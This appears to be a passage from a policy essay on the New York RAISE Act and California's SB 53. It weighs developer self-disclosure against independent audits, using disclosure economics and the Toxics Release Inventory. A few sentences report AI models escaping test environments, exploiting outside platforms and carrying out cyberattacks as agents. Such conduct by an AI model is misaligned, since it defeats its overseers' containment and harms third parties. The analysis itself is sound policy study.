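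This time opponents did object to audits in writing. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that annual independent audits would slow innovation and act as a barrier to entry, especially for new companies. The claim about barriers to entry is doubtful. The version that passed applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes, and few new companies spend that much. Cost and delay could still have mattered to the companies the bill covered.

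Accounts differ on when the audit requirement was removed from New York's RAISE Act. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists audits among the duties in the bill that the legislature sent to Governor Hochul. But MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* says that amendments removed both the audits and whistleblower protections before the legislature passed the bill. It adds that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of the bill as passed, describes an annual review by the developer itself.

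MultiState's version is more convincing because it describes the specific change to the text. The confusion may come from an earlier draft. California's committee argued in July 2025 that New York's passage of RAISE showed the potential importance of auditing, but it cited the bill's "A" version, and the legislature passed the "B" version. If MultiState is right, one of the committee's arguments for adding audits to SB 53 relied on a requirement that New York had already dropped.

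Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the June votes as 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. The bill was still much stronger than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. With these records, an investigator could have seen that Alder tested its model without web search, and rerun the test with web search enabled.

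New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, then sign the original on the understanding that the legislature will pass the agreed changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul had used this procedure for roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that in December 2025 she proposed replacing the text of RAISE with a near-copy of SB 53. AI companies had been asking for RAISE to follow SB 53 more closely.

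Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors got the 72-hour deadline for incident reports restored and secured a requirement for more detailed frameworks and the new oversight office. They lost the ban on unsafe releases and the plan to use computing spending instead of revenue to decide which developers the law covers. That plan would have reached companies with heavy investment but few sales, and Chinese developers with lower revenue. The agreement also cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

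Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, and Gounardes introduced the replacement, S 8828, on January 8, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The replacement has no audit requirement and omits the earlier bill's duty to keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests. The New York State Senate's announcement of the deal, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, says developers' plans must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which a reader could easily mistake for a duty to use them.

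### Competing explanations

Disclosure was an easier demand because leading developers already did much of it. Anthropic told California's legislature that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. It also saw an advantage in a legal requirement, because competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back on safety work and publish less. In New York, Bores argued that many companies had volunteered to write safety plans but no law required them to follow those plans, as quoted in Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*.

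This explains why disclosure had support inside the industry, but both states' laws went beyond existing practice. California added penalties for breaking a published framework and a duty to report serious incidents to the state, and both remained after the September cuts. Existing practice also cannot explain why even an audit requirement four years away was removed.

A shortage of auditors is a better reason to hesitate to require audits. Commenters on the California working group's draft report said that the field was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. Critics had raised the same concern about three other California bills on AI auditing. SB 1047 would have created a board to write auditing standards, but SB 53 had no such body, so two auditors could have applied quite different ideas of "substantial" compliance.

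The shortage of auditors gave opponents a respectable argument, but lawmakers did not have to delete the clause because of it. The committee had already accepted that auditors were scarce, which is why it chose 2030. It also argued that the requirement should come before the market, because a legal requirement would give people a reason to become auditors. If lawmakers had still been worried about supply in September, they could have moved the date or told an agency to write standards. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement that begins in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have.

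The evidence on trade secrets is mixed, but companies clearly worried about confidentiality. In a July letter, the trade groups compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the positions of its cameras and guards online. In September they warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the risk summaries that developers sent to the state. Chamber of Progress, another industry association, said detailed transparency reports could help competitors and attackers.

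These are all objections to disclosure, which passed anyway. An audit would have exposed less to the public, because the developer would have kept the full report and the summary sent to the Attorney General would have been exempt from public records requests. However, an auditor could have demanded documents that the company never meant to show anyone, and the clause did not itself bind the auditor to secrecy. A developer could have dealt with most of that risk through a confidentiality agreement. Concern about trade secrets therefore explains the cuts to what companies must publish much better than it explains the removal of the audits.

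Legal exposure better explains the removal of the audit clause. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The July clause would have required a paid expert to list such violations every year, keep the list on file for five years and alert the Attorney General, the only official who could sue. Deleting the clause left developers bound by their frameworks but removed the state's most regular way of learning about a breach. The Attorney General now depends largely on whistleblowers, published documents and developers' own reports.

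The trade groups cared about liability in general, since they asked for time to correct violations, an intent requirement for false statements and smaller penalties for paperwork errors. But none of the letters reprinted in the committee's analyses mentions that an audit report could become evidence in court, so this motive is inferred from how the clause would have worked. Some companies might have welcomed a clean audit as a defence, and the working group suggested that outside verification could reduce their liability.

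Fear of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, affected both bills. In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on December 11, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE. New York had a practical reason to copy California, because matching laws are harder to attack as a confusing patchwork than different ones. Anthropic wrote in its letter that it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations".

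The timing of federal efforts to block state AI laws explains the removal of audits less well. California's committee added audits two weeks after the moratorium failed in the Senate, and lawmakers deleted them three months before Trump's order. New York probably dropped its audits while the moratorium was still alive in Congress, so the threat could have played a part. But the moratorium threatened disclosure laws too, so it gave states a reason to pass a modest law or none at all, rather than a reason to remove audits in particular.

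Lobbying is the explanation with the most direct evidence. California's committee attributed the cuts to opposition concerns, and much of the September text followed the trade groups' July requests. In New York, a coalition specifically attacked the audits, and companies later asked for California's wording and largely got it. While Hochul was considering the bill, Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports the AI industry, ran advertisements against Bores's congressional campaign. Gounardes told the news outlet City & State that technology and venture capital firms had been "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws", in remarks Route Fifty published.

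The same groups opposed both the audit and disclosure duties, so lobbying alone cannot explain why only the audit duties were removed. The concessions did not end their opposition. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were still registered against SB 53 on September 11, and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. However, the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

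The most likely reason is that the audits were easier to give up than the disclosure duties. In California, a committee had asked for the audits, not the campaign behind the bill. In a July letter, the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, and its allies named four of the working group's recommendations as the basis for the bill: disclosure of safety practices, disclosure of test results, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Third-party assessment was not among them. Removing the audits would also change nothing until 2030, whereas removing the framework or the transparency report would have left little of the bill. This explanation fits New York less well, because the sponsors there had wanted audits from the start. A later bill in the New York State Senate would restore an annual outside check of whether each large developer follows its own framework.

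## The argument that publication can replace external testing

Without a required audit or outside test, the public depends mainly on what developers choose to report. Publication could do the work of external testing only if five things were true:

1. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do.
2. A duty to publish makes them turn that knowledge into specific claims.
3. Penalties and the risk of exposure deter them from making false claims.
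4. People outside the company read the claims and check them.
5. Publicity or regulators then make developers change what they do.

The argument depends on every premise. If Alder publishes an honest, detailed report but nobody reads it, the missing search tool goes unnoticed. If an expert notices but Alder releases the model anyway, the public is no safer.

The main defenders of SB 53 say that disclosure is the right first step while the science of testing is immature. They do not claim that all five premises hold well enough to make outside testing unnecessary. But until a state adds something to disclosure, it is acting as if the premises do hold that well.

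### The case for disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues start from the first premise, that frontier developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. They cite two older industries as examples of what can happen when companies keep such knowledge to themselves. Cigarette manufacturers campaigned to make the science on smoking look unsettled, even though their own research confirmed that it was harmful. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of similar motives.

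A duty to publish internal research might have brought this evidence out much sooner, but it would not have stopped the companies from misleading the public about what the evidence meant. Bommasani and colleagues write of the tobacco case that "transparency alone is insufficient," and they call for independent ways to check what an industry says.

The case for a legal duty is easier to make on the second premise, because voluntary publication had left large gaps. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. Developers averaged 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them. A required report also gives critics specific claims to dispute, such as "Alder 4 scored below our threshold," instead of general assurances that are hard to refute, such as "We take biological risk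 seriously."

The US Constitution may limit how specific the law can require developers' disclosures to be. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not too burdensome. Courts would probably be more willing to uphold a requirement to publish the number of test runs than one to publish an opinion on whether the model is dangerous.

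The third premise depends on enforcement, and California has shown that it will take a leading developer to court. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). However, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold OpenAI responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Those attacks had victims who could report them, whereas a false test result might have no victims until much later.

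For the fourth premise, Bommasani and colleagues argue that citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to spot harm from technology, so companies should usually publish information instead of giving it only to officials. They add that thousands of people are willing to evaluate AI models, far more than any company employs or hires, and that these people have more varied backgrounds. This is a good argument for letting outsiders test models, but it supports publication less directly, because someone who has only Alder's report can criticise the test but cannot repeat it.

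The fifth premise is that disclosure changes what companies do. Bommasani and colleagues describe a possible "race to the top", in which companies adopt better practices because everyone can see who has fallen behind. Governments could also use the information to choose which AI products to buy, write better laws and direct limited enforcement resources. But the race they describe requires companies' safety measures to be "publicly disclosed and verified", and without verification a company can appear safer than its competitors just by writing a more reassuring report.

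Disclosure also has practical advantages over compulsory testing. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so publishing it costs relatively little, and governments do not have to choose the tests. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policies because AI changes so quickly, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence needed to write later rules.

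Other defenders make similar points. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that experts still lack agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and that the law leaves room to build rules around demonstrated risks. Dean Ball, a policy writer, doubts that policymakers could design good standards yet. But he concedes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that, where companies automate AI research, the public relies mainly on "faith in the frontier labs".

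These endorsements are not independent, because some of the same people worked on more than one of the publications. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and *Trust but Verify*, and co-wrote the 2025 commentary. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic. Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, is now at OpenAI. Both men finished their work on *Trust but Verify* before they moved, and their new jobs do not make the arguments wrong.

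Outside evaluators have limited access and want to be invited back. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described the wish to be invited back as "soft pressure" at a California Senate hearing, according to CalMatters. Defenders of publication can also cite these weaknesses, but they don't make self-assessment more reliable, since a developer has even more reason than its contractor to want a good result.

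Bommasani and colleagues also point out that even better publication can only convey what the developer knows, and they think developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new and complex technology. Even if the first premise is true and developers know the most, they may not know enough for publication to replace external testing. If Alder never tested its model with web search, even a completely candid report could not show what that test would have found.

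### When readers can trust a self-report

Economists have studied a general version of this problem, in which one side has information and an interest in how the other side responds to it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that under some conditions even voluntary disclosure reveals all of that information.

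Suppose every developer has a danger score for its model, from 0 for harmless to 100 for extremely dangerous, and scores are spread evenly across the scale. Customers prefer safer models. Each developer can publish its score or say nothing, but it cannot lie, because anyone can check a published score.

If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume an average score of 50. Developers with scores below 50 would then gain by publishing. Customers would then know that the silent developers scored between 50 and 100, and would assume an average of 75. Developers below 75 would now publish, which would raise the assumed average for the rest to 87.5, and so on. In the end, only the developer of the most dangerous possible model would have nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this "unravelling". Customers can therefore assume the worst about any developer that stays silent,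 and developers don't need to be forced by law to publish.

The result holds only if publishing costs little, readers know that the developer has a score, and they are suspicious enough when the developer doesn't publish it. People often aren't suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), reports laboratory experiments in which readers were too trusting when someone withheld information, and people with bad news often kept quiet.

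Above all, readers must be able to check the published score. In this theory, disclosure depends on verification, so it cannot replace it. If an independent laboratory could cheaply confirm any developer's score, companies with safe models would want to use the laboratory, and the others would find it hard to explain why they had not.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes what happens when nobody can check a statement and lying carries no penalty. In a version of the paper's standard example, a regulator wants to match restrictions to danger, so a model with a danger score of 70 should get restrictions of 70. The developer wants restrictions 10 points lighter. If the regulator believed the exact scores developers reported, a developer whose model scored 70 would report 60, so the regulator cannot believe those reports.

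The developer can still credibly say whether its score is below or above 70. A regulator who hears "below 70" sets restrictions at 35, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above 70" sets them at 85. A developer at exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either result, so it has no preference between the two messages. Developers with lower scores prefer to report "below 70" and those with higher scores prefer "above 70", so none of them gains by lying. But the regulator learns only which side of 70 the score is on. If the developer wanted restrictions at least 25 points below its score, the regulator could not trust any message, even from an honest developer.

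A transparency report under SB 53 falls between these two cases. Lying in one is risky, because a false statement can bring a penalty and an employee may reveal it. The more likely the state is to detect a lie and punish it, the closer the report comes to one that readers can check. How easily a lie can be proved also depends on the wording of the claim. An investigator with access to the logs could show that Alder's score of 44% was false, but would find it much harder to prove that a model gives novices "meaningful" help.

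Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined a different case, in which readers may not know whether a company has any evidence to disclose. Suppose again that readers can check published scores, but only three-quarters of developers have tested their models. The rest cannot prove that they never ran a test. Unravelling now stops partway. Developers with scores below about 67 publish, while those with higher (worse) scores stay silent, as do the developers that ran no test.

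The untested models are 25% of the total and have an average danger of 50. The tested models with scores above 67 are another 25% (a third of the three-quarters that were tested) and average about 83. The average for the whole silent group is therefore about 67. A developer with a score of 95 does better by staying silent, because readers cannot tell it apart from a developer with no result.

SB 53 removes some of this uncertainty. A large developer cannot stay completely silent, because readers would notice a missing transparency report. But the law does not specifically require developers to report the number of test runs, so readers know that Alder has evidence about virology but not how much of it they are seeing.

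### How selective reporting weakens a "safe" result

A calculation shows how much the hidden results can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that a model is dangerous. Each test detects a dangerous model 40% of the time and never flags a safe one. The tests are independent, so if one misses the danger, the next is no more likely to miss it.

Let *m* be the chance that a dangerous model still gets a published "safe" result. A safe model always gets one. The probability that a model reported as safe is in fact dangerous is then:

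(0.2 × *m*) ÷ (0.2 × *m* + 0.8)

If the developer chooses one test in advance and publishes whatever happens, a dangerous model passes 60% of the time. The probability that a passing model is dangerous is then 0.12 ÷ 0.92, or about 13%, down from 20% before the test, so a pass gives readers some reassurance.

Now suppose the developer runs three tests and publishes only the most reassuring result. A dangerous model gets a published "safe" result unless all three tests detect the danger, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time, so it gets one 93.6% of the time. The probability that a model with a published "safe" result is dangerous is therefore 0.1872 ÷ 0.9872, or about 19%, almost the same as the 20% before any testing.

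Readers learn much more if the developer instead publishes all three results and all three are "safe". A dangerous model passes all three tests only 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the probability that the model is dangerous falls to about 5%.

| What the developer does | Chance that a dangerous model gets this "safe" report | Probability that a model with this report is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
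| Runs one test chosen in advance and publishes the result | 60% | 13% |
| Runs three tests and publishes only the most reassuring | 93.6% | 19% |
| Runs three tests and publishes them all, and all are "safe" | 21.6% | 5% |

The first two reports could be worded identically. A reader who mistook the selected result for that of a single planned test would put the danger at 13% when it was 19%. The report could mislead by leaving out the other two tests, even if everything it said about the published test were true.

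Selective reporting also hurts honest developers. Suppose readers think that half of all developers run one planned test and half run three and report the best, and that safe and dangerous models are equally common in both groups. Readers would then put the chance that a model reported as "safe" is dangerous at about 16%. A developer that ran one planned test would get less credit than it earned, so it would have a reason to want someone to confirm how it tested.

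The 20% and 40% are invented, and real tests do raise false alarms. If each test wrongly flagged a safe model 10% of the time, the probability that the model is unsafe would be about 14% after it passed one planned test and still 19% after it passed the best of three. Because false alarms happen, a team that believes its model is safe may also discard a failed test in good faith, thinking the test was faulty.

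The assumption of independence matters more. If Alder ran all three tests without web search, they would tend to miss the same dangers. In the extreme case, where the three tests always agree, choosing which results to publish does no harm because they are all the same. But three tests are then no better than one, and the probability stays at 13% even if Alder publishes everything.

A compliance auditor could deal with selection by counting the tests in the logs, but fixing weak testing requires a better test. If outside evaluators used stronger elicitation and detected 80% of dangerous models, a single planned test with a "safe" result would lower the probability that the model is dangerous to 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5%. Alder could run such a test itself, but readers would need a reason to believe that it had.

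### Objections and replies

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three gaps in disclosure laws: between a law's goals and the information it requires, between the duty to disclose and its enforcement, and between disclosure and any change in conduct. They write about training data, not safety tests, but the same questions apply to SB 53. Five of the researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the California report, so some experts who favour disclosure also criticise disclosure laws.

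Shen and colleagues call the first problem a "specification gap". For example, a rule might require a developer to say whether its training data contains personal information, but a person who wants to know whether the company used *her* information would need a way to query the data. SB 53, which is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, has a similar gap, because someone judging whether Alder's test was adequate needs far more than a summary.

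Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law also sets no minimum for safety itself. A company could say that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. If it discovered such a risk in a model already on the market, the law would not require it to address the risk. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, from Stanford Law School, makes the related criticism that developers have to describe what they do but not prove that it works.

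One reply is that a company with such a framework would have to admit its indifference publicly, and customers and legislators could respond. The objection is also weaker against a developer whose framework makes specific promises, because those promises are binding.

The enforcement gap is harder to answer. Advocates often compare AI disclosure to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues argue that these labels are a cautionary example. When the US Food and Drug Administration checked a random sample of foods in 1994, 48% of the products had labels that misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food should be easier to check than AI, because a laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C but has no way to buy the test runs that Alder discarded.

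Shen and colleagues say that enforcement needs a clearly responsible agency, enough resources and proportionate penalties. SB 53 does better on agency responsibility and penalties than California's law on training data, which names no enforcement agency and would probably rely on penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. But SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold. The Stanford commentary adds that the Attorney General, who alone can enforce SB 53, has many other responsibilities.

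Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the state to act mainly in egregious cases, because the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. Whistleblowers may expose some deceptions, but they won't expose a weak test that the whole team trusts.

Liability may even discourage candour. Shen and colleagues note that a developer may rationally accept the penalty for not disclosing its training data, because accurate disclosure could expose it to larger copyright claims. A frank account of a model's dangers could likewise help someone sue the company. Bommasani and colleagues expect the opposite for companies with good practices, since published and verified evidence could protect them in court. Both effects are plausible, but together they give the companies with the worst practices, which the public most needs to know about, the strongest reason to say little.

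Even so, disclosure could be right as a temporary measure if governments learn from it and then act. Reason Foundation accepts that the reports may become box-ticking, and says that SB 53 should be judged by whether the reports help the state respond to risks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California needs a stronger system of evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation is more worried about a federal copy of the law, because California's legislature can update a weak law fairly quickly, but Congress might leave one in place for years.

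California has started to reconsider. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a group of experts to consider how developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments could be independently verified (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). On November 18, the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations.

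California's move from a modest law to a stronger proposal is only weak evidence that published self-assessments can lead a state to act. The state seems to have acted because of incidents involving AI models. The governor's office justified the change by citing dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, along with concern about companies using AI to build new AI models. It did not cite anything officials had learned from developers' transparency reports. Defenders could still see the episode as their approach working, because the state began with a modest law and learned more before proposing a stronger one.

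The third gap that Shen and colleagues identify is in the final premise, that disclosure changes what companies do. The Stanford commentary describes the usual theory, in which investors and customers abandon careless companies, campaigners demand reform, and executives protect their reputations. It rejects this theory for frontier AI, arguing that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels did not end obesity.

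These examples show that disclosure did not solve a problem, but not that it had no effect, since the problem might have been worse without it. The banks that failed in 2008 also had independent auditors, so the crash is as much evidence against audits as against disclosure. A fairer test would compare companies' behaviour before and after they had to publish.

Critics also worry about "transparency washing", in which a company publishes a great deal without changing anything. Bommasani and colleagues reply that disclosure is more likely to lead to action if it is public, follows clear standards and comes with a plan for who will analyse it and what decisions will depend on it. The state laws satisfy the first condition but do much less about the other two. In at least one encouraging precedent, American factories reported large reductions in the toxic material they released after a 1986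 law made them publish the amounts.

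## The Toxics Release Inventory: what unverified self-reporting achieved

In 1984 a disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed many people who lived nearby. Two years later the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) calls it the most famous example of regulation by disclosure. The inventory doesn't limit releases. Congress wanted neighbours, consumers and campaigners to see the figures and pressure polluters.

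The inventory is a useful precedent for SB 53 because factories report their own releases and no outside party has to verify the figures. Supporters of disclosure often cite the large fall in reported releases as evidence that publication changes what companies do. Their argument requires that reported releases fell, that actual releases also fell, and that disclosure caused the decline.

### What factories report and who checks it

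The U.S. Code section *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011) sets the reporting rules. They first applied to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can add other industries. A plant must report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The list grew from just over 300 chemicals in 1987 to more than 600 by 1995, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005).

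By July 1 each year, the plant sends EPA and its state a standard form for each chemical. The plant reports how much entered the air, water or land in the previous calendar year and how it treated its waste. EPA must require common units and put the results in a database that the public can reach by computer. Reporting is fairly cheap. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a sceptical article in the *California Law Review*, cites a 2002 EPA estimate of about $1,100 and just under 20 hours of work per response.

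The cost is low partly because the law doesn't require plants to measure their releases. If they have no readily available data, they can give "reasonable estimates". A senior manager signs the form, but certifies only that the amounts are accurate based on such estimates, according to the text reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Toxic chemical release reporting form and instructions*.

A plant can estimate or check a release by subtracting what it can account for from what it bought, an approach the National Academies describe. Suppose a plant buys 100,000 pounds of a solvent and calculates that 97,000 pounds went into its products or broke down during treatment. It would estimate a release of 3,000 pounds. But a small, honest error can make the reported release badly wrong. If the 97,000 figure is 2% too high, the true release is about 4,900 pounds.

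EPA does some checking. It calls facilities that report especially large releases or large changes from the year before, according to its *TRI Data Quality*. A call may catch a misplaced decimal point, but EPA still has to rely on the plant's explanation. The agency has also surveyed some sites in person, although *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes these surveys as voluntary and confidential. Bui puts the usual sample at about 50 plants, while 21,752 facilities reported in 2022, according to E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013*.

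Some mistakes are visible in the published data. Bui found plants whose total releases were smaller than the sum of their releases to air, water and land. Researchers widely regard the figures for 1987, the first year, as unreliable, and many begin their comparisons with 1988.

### The fall in reported releases

According to Bui, reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and rose in only three states and the District of Columbia. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* cites an EPA figure of 58% for the decline from 1988 to 2005.

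Releases fell more slowly in later years. EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2018* (2020) reports that they fell 9% between 2007 and 2018, or 34% excluding metal mining, whose releases can dominate the total. Between 2014 and 2023, EPA recorded a 21% fall, with releases to air down 32%. Total releases were 4.25 billion pounds in 2006, according to EPA's *2006 TRI Public Data Release*, and 3.3 billion in 2022, according to E&E News.

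These figures don't form one continuous series, because EPA has changed which chemicals and industries the inventory covers. Its trend graphs include only chemicals that plants had to report in every year shown. This removes the effect of adding chemicals to the list, but the plants' estimates could still be wrong.

### Whether factories really released less

A plant can disappear from the data without becoming much cleaner. Suppose it uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 4,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,800. Its releases have fallen by only 200 pounds, but its use is now below the reporting threshold, so the reported national total falls by 4,000. Bennear (2008) used Massachusetts data in *What do we really know?* to estimate how much such thresholds affect the conclusions people draw from these records.

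The reporting threshold for making or processing a chemical fell from 75,000 pounds for the first reports to 50,000 for the second and 25,000 from the third onwards. More plants should therefore have entered the data after 1988 and pushed the total up, which makes the reported fall somewhat more impressive. In December 2006 EPA reduced the detail available by issuing a rule that, according to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, allowed more facilities to file a short form instead of a full report.

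*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues that the apparent reductions were largely "paper changes". Some companies reduced releases at their own sites by passing the waste to someone else. The article also cites early studies in which actual releases were up to 2.5 times the reported amount. But if every plant always reported 40% of its true releases, a 45% fall in reported releases would still mean a 45% fall in actual releases. The trend is misleading only if plants' estimates became more optimistic over time, or if plants moved more of their waste outside the reporting rules.

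Plants don't control the EPA's air monitors, so the monitors' readings can be used to check the plants' reports. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported air emissions with concentrations at these monitors. When reported emissions fell sharply, the measured concentrations did not always fall by a similar amount. This is good evidence that some reports were wrong, although the comparison isn't exact. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, so concentrations could stay high even after a large plant had cut its emissions.

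The same study examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many natural collections of numbers, the share that begin with the digit *d* is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. This pattern is called Benford's law. If a chemical's monitored concentrations follow a similar declining pattern, honest estimates of its emissions should too. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't distinguish deliberate lying from guesswork or heavy rounding.

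There is also evidence of real improvement. Bui studied oil refineries, which report large releases and can't easily switch to unlisted chemicals, because crude oil makes up more than 90% of their inputs. Between 1988 and 1995, their reported toxic air releases fell by about 40%, or some 42 million pounds. Their releases to water rose by more than half, but this increase was less than 3 million pounds. The industry's total output grew over the same period.

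Those release figures are self-reported too, but Bui also used census data on the refineries' costs and revenue. When a refinery reported lower releases for its size, its productivity fell slightly, by about 1.2% for a typical large reduction. That fall makes it more likely that at least some of the clean-up was real, because controlling pollution costs far more than changing a reported figure.

Monitoring across the country also shows cleaner air, though not always because of factories. EPA's *Air Toxics* reports that between 1994 and 1999 average concentrations of benzene fell by 40% and lead by 47%, but most benzene came from vehicles, which don't report to the inventory. Actual factory releases probably fell, but the published totals don't reliably show by how much.

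### Whether disclosure caused the fall

Nobody tracked these releases nationally before 1987, so researchers can't compare the trend before and after disclosure began. They have instead looked for signs of the pressure that publication was supposed to create.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied what happened when EPA first released the data in June 1989. Print journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures. Shareholders in the reporting companies also earned lower returns than the shares' usual relationship with the market would predict (negative "abnormal returns"), and the difference was statistically significant.

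*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the inventory data became public later reduced their emissions more than others in their industry. This is the best evidence that disclosure led investors to punish polluters and that polluters responded.

But the first year's figures were unreliable, which may explain part of the pattern. A company that overestimated its releases would have alarmed investors, then appeared to reduce those releases when it corrected the mistake. Companies with unexpectedly high releases may also have been able to cut them most cheaply, regardless of how their share prices moved.

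Bui found a statistical problem in the share-price studies. They treated each company's abnormal return as independent, but all the companies had the same announcement date, so other news that day could have moved many of their shares together. If *n* companies have returns with the same variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, the variance of their average return is:

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) ÷ *n*

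With 100 companies and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is about six times what it would be if the companies were independent, so the standard error is about 2.4 times as large. A fall that appeared to be three standard errors below zero would really be only about 1.2 below, which could easily be chance. Bui corrected for this problem and found no significant abnormal returns for petroleum companies around the announcements. Bui tested only that industry, so Hamilton's result could still hold in others.

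House buyers seem to have reacted even less. In *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, Bui and Mayer compared reported releases with house prices in Massachusetts and could rule out a price increase of more than 0.5% after large declines in releases. They doubt that the public can process complex information about hazardous emissions.

Government action has stronger support as an explanation. Bui divided states into those that relied on the federal inventory, those with additional programmes to prevent pollution, and those with targets for cutting toxic releases by between 10% and 70%. Refineries in states with targets had significantly lower releases relative to their capacity. But Bui classified the states by their rules in 1999, after the period studied, so some states may have adopted targets because their plants were already getting cleaner.

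Ordinary pollution rules also reduced toxic releases as a side effect. Refineries' toxic air releases rose and fell with their emissions of already regulated pollutants, such as sulphur oxides, and were lower when plants spent more on controlling those pollutants. Bui concludes that disclosure may have helped but was not the only cause. If it did help, Bui thinks it was most likely because state and local governments used the data to write stricter rules.

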